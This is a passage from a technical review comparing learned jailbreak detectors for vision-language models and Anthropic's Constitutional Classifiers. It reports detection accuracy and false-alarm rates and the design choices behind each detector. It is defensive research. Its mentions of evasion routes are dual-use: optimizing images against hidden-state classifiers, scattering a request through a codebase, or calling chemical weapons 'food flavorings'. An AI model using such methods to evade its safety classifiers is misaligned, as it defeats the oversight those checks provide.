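AUROC for MML rose on all three models, to 0.991 on LLaVA and CogVLM and 0.961 on Qwen2.5-VL. But AUROC for JOOD fell on all three, from 0.967–0.989 to 0.900–0.946. The average rose slightly on two models and fell on the third. The developers kept the original version, although neither version is better for every attack.

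### What the classifiers may have learned

The classifiers could partly be distinguishing kinds of text instead of recognizing harm, because GQA consists of questions about pictures and AdvBench consists mostly of instructions. To test whether the results depended on AdvBench, Liang and colleagues trained on HarmBench's harmful requests instead. The average AUROC hardly changed on two models and rose from 0.971 to 0.985 on CogVLM. They take this as evidence that the classifiers learned general signs of unsafe intent. The swap rules out quirks of AdvBench as the explanation, but HarmBench also contains many instructions, so the classifiers could still be separating instructions from questions. Training on harmless and harmful instructions with similar wording would be a better test.

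They also tested whether the detector mistakes unfamiliar harmless questions for attacks, using art, computer science and mathematics questions from MMMU, a university-level benchmark. On LLaVA, the mathematics questions scored 0.113 on average, close to MM-Vet2's 0.104 and far below 0.480, the lowest average for any attack. The gap was narrower on CogVLM, where the mathematics questions averaged 0.105 and the lowest-scoring attack averaged 0.225. These averages don't show how many individual questions the detector would flag.

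The developers acknowledge that they didn't test future attacks designed to manipulate the hidden states. An attacker with access to the model could optimize an image to lower the classifiers' probabilities, much as others have optimized prompts for low perplexity.

### JailDAM and unfamiliar harmless inputs

Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, also trained an autoencoder on safe inputs, but their detector does not use the protected model's hidden states, so it can run in front of closed models. It relies on a "memory" of 40 harmful concepts per category, which GPT-4o wrote from policies on harmful content. The concepts for privacy violations included "tracking pixels" and "biometric leaks".

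JailDAM uses CLIP to convert the concepts and each input into embeddings. It then computes how strongly the input resembles each concept, separately for text and image:

Z = softmax(E · Pᵀ / √d)

where E is the input's embedding, P is the table of concept embeddings and d is the length of an embedding. The softmax turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to 1. The autoencoder learns to rebuild these shares for safe inputs, and JailDAM flags inputs that it rebuilds badly.

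JailDAM also updates its memory during use. When an input matches a concept strongly enough, JailDAM subtracts a weighted sum of the most similar concepts from the input's embedding. The remainder, which represents what the memory doesn't yet cover, replaces the least-used concept. In the developers' tests, these updates raised the AUROC from 0.904 to 0.947 on MM-SafetyBench, from 0.838 to 0.945 on FigStep and from 0.853 to 0.873 on JailBreakV-28K. Their main results list higher values for FigStep (0.961) and JailBreakV-28K (0.947).

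All the harmless inputs in these tests came from MM-Vet, which also supplied the training data, so the tests couldn't show how well detection works on other kinds of harmless input. When Hua and colleagues added medical questions and text-only instructions, precision fell from 0.949 to 0.569. Adding harmless inputs lowers precision in any case, but the AUROC, which doesn't depend on their number, fell too.

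The reconstruction errors explain the drop. They averaged 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions. JailDAM had learned what MM-Vet inputs look like, and the harmless medical questions resembled those inputs slightly less, on average, than the attacks did. Learning to Detect did well on a harder test than JailDAM's original one, because its harmless test inputs came from a different collection than its training inputs, but that test did not include medical images.

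JailDAM was designed to detect requests hidden in the structure of an image, not perturbation attacks, in which the altered photograph may not resemble any concept in JailDAM's memory. When other researchers tested it on LLaVA at a false positive rate of at most 5%, it caught over 90% of FigStep and JailBreakV attacks but only 34% of attacks made with JAMLLM, which optimizes pixels.

### Simple distances beat elaborate detectors

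Hua and colleagues showed that JailDAM's original test was easy. They took LLaVA's hidden states from layer 16 and measured how far each input was from 414 harmless examples in MM-Vet2. One version used the distance to the nearest few examples. The other used the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the examples spread in each direction:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the input's hidden state, μ is the average of the harmless examples and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose two measurements of harmless inputs vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average on the first measurement has a distance of 5, but one 5 units away on the second has a distance of 0.5.

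The nearest-neighbor version had an AUROC of 0.964 and the Mahalanobis version 0.994, compared with 0.955 for JailDAM. Both also beat GradSafe and HiddenDetect by a wide margin, without using any attack examples.

The result doesn't show that these distances detect jailbreaks, because harmless inputs from a single collection have a lot in common, and a detector can do well by recognizing the collection. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.977 even with features from FLAVA, a general image-and-text model unrelated to LLaVA's safety training. When Hua and colleagues trained simple classifiers on FLAVA's features and tested them on their more mixed set of inputs, the best AUROC was only 0.617.

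### Adding examples of attacks

Hua and colleagues built detectors that compare an input with both harmless and harmful examples, to distinguish harmful intent from unfamiliarity. Their 1,000 harmful training examples include 300 plain requests from AdvBench and 700 jailbreaks, of which 150 are handwritten text prompts and 550 are inputs from JailbreakV-28K. The detectors therefore depend on attack-specific data, although they were tested on attack types absent from training.

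A small network first compresses the hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 256. Its training keeps examples from the same dataset close together and pushes harmless and harmful examples apart. The Mahalanobis version then computes

score = distance to the nearest harmless dataset − distance to the nearest harmful dataset

so a high score means that the input lies closer to known harmful examples. The other version uses distances to individual examples instead of whole datasets.

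On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 0.986 and the nearest-neighbor version 0.977, compared with 0.901 for HiddenDetect. The nearest-neighbor version caught 94.1% of harmful inputs but also flagged 10.1% of harmless ones. If one input in 100 were harmful, about 9% of the inputs it flagged would be harmful, roughly twice the share for HiddenDetect.

Hua and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what harmful examples contribute by modifying JailDAM. They trained a second autoencoder on harmful examples and scored each input by the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. The AUROC rose from 0.789 to 0.915. The share of harmful inputs caught rose from 70.6% to 93.4%, while the share of harmless inputs flagged fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. At the chosen thresholds, the harmful examples mainly helped the detector catch more attacks, although the researchers had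 added them to reduce false alarms.

Harmful examples help less when a new attack resembles none of them. Both detectors missed multi-turn attacks until the training data included 5 to 10 such conversations. Detection on the original datasets remained reliable afterward, and Hua and colleagues present the result as evidence that the detectors adapt quickly. But an operator would first have to notice the new attack and collect those examples, and the first attacks would get through.

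### JailNeurons also depends on known attacks

In *From "Sure" to "Sorry"*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) look for JailNeurons, their name for the individual values in a hidden state that allow a jailbreak to succeed. They train their detector on attacks, assuming that the defender has a small set of successful jailbreaks as well as harmless inputs.

For each layer, a program learns a mask m, with a number between 0 and 1 for every value in the hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state by 1 − m and minimizes

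λ · Σ mⱼ + loss for answering "Sorry"

The first term penalizes large masks, and the second is small when the masked model refuses the jailbreak. The program therefore searches for a small group of values whose removal makes the model refuse instead of comply. The detector selects these values from every third or fifth layer, depending on the model, and passes them to a linear classifier trained on jailbreaks and harmless inputs.

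How well it worked on other attacks depended on the jailbreaks it had learned from. The table gives the share of attacks caught on LLaVA at a false positive rate of at most 5%:

| Detector | JailBreakV | FigStep | JAMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailNeurons, trained on JailBreakV | 99.7% | 100% | 94.2% |
| JailNeurons, trained on FigStep | 73.2% | 100% | 52.4% |
| GradSafe | 86.2% | 74.2% | 53.4% |
| JailGuard | 67.6% | 53.2% | 71.0% |
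| CIDER | 42.6% | 1.0% | 76.6% |

The version trained on FigStep did worse than GradSafe on JailBreakV, and worse than all three hand-made rules on JAMLLM. A rule learned from a single attack can therefore generalize less well than a hand-made one. The version trained on JailBreakV did much better, probably because that collection contains several kinds of attack. Gan and colleagues note that FigStep is one of them, so only JAMLLM was a new kind of attack for this version.

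The choice of harmless training data mattered just as much. When that data was MM-Vet, the detector flagged at most 2.2% of the inputs in each of five harmless test sets. When it was MM-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, the detector flagged 34.6% of text-only prompts and 16.8% of MM-Vet questions. Gan and colleagues suspect that it had learned superficial features, such as multiple-choice answers or the presence of an image.

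### A deployed safeguard trained on synthetic examples

Companies can also generate training examples instead of waiting for attackers to supply them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company protects its Claude models this way, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is allowed, and use it to generate training data. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making banned chemical weapons.

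The first classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute use by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. Because they checked inputs and outputs separately, attackers could evade them by scattering a request through a codebase or having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings".

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents the successor, which works in two stages. A linear classifier on the model's hidden states screens all traffic. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more compute, combining the same kind of classifier with a separate model that reads the question and the answer together. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

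During a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. In about 198,000 attempts to break it, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works across many harmful questions. Anthropic estimates that the system increases computation by about 1%.

Anthropic reported these figures about its own system. They aren't comparable with the AUROC values for vision-language models, because the system focuses on a narrower range of harm and also checks the model's answers, and Anthropic gives no separate results for attacks that use images. Still, the figures show that a learned detector can run on real traffic with far fewer false alarms than the research detectors produced in their tests.

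### Choices that people still make by hand

In each of these systems, people decide which data represent normal use, where in the model to look and how strict to be. Some of these choices make little difference, while others matter as much as the choice of a hand-made rule:

| Detector | Choice | Options compared | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Detect | accuracy a layer needs to be kept | 80% to 99% | average AUROC stayed between 0.970 and 0.990 |
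| Learning to Detect | source of harmful requests | AdvBench or HarmBench | AUROC for MML on CogVLM: 0.880 or 0.960 |
| Nearest-neighbor contrastive detector | tokens read on LLaVA | the last one or the average of all | AUROC: 0.977 or 0.727 |
| JailNeurons | refusal word used to find the values | "sorry" or "unfortunately" | accuracy on harmless text prompts: 95.6% or 72.2% |
| JailNeurons | harmless training data | MM-Vet or MM-Bench | harmless text prompts flagged: 1.9% or 34.6% |

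The contrastive detectors also use a hand-made formula to choose a layer. The formula combines three measures of how well the hidden states separate harmless prompts from harmful ones with almost the same wording. JailDAM's developers decided how GPT-4o should turn policies into concepts, and Anthropic's staff decide what the constitution allows.

Thresholds remain a problem because they depend on the harmless inputs used to set them. Liang and colleagues set their threshold using inputs from MM-Vet2, which also supplied the harmless test inputs, so an operator whose users send different kinds of inputs might see more false alarms. Hua and colleagues set theirs on part of the training data and repeated the experiment 20 times with different random starting points. On LLaVA, the nearest-neighbor detector flagged 1.7% of harmless inputs in its best run and 10.1% on average, with a standard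 deviation of 6.1 percentage points.
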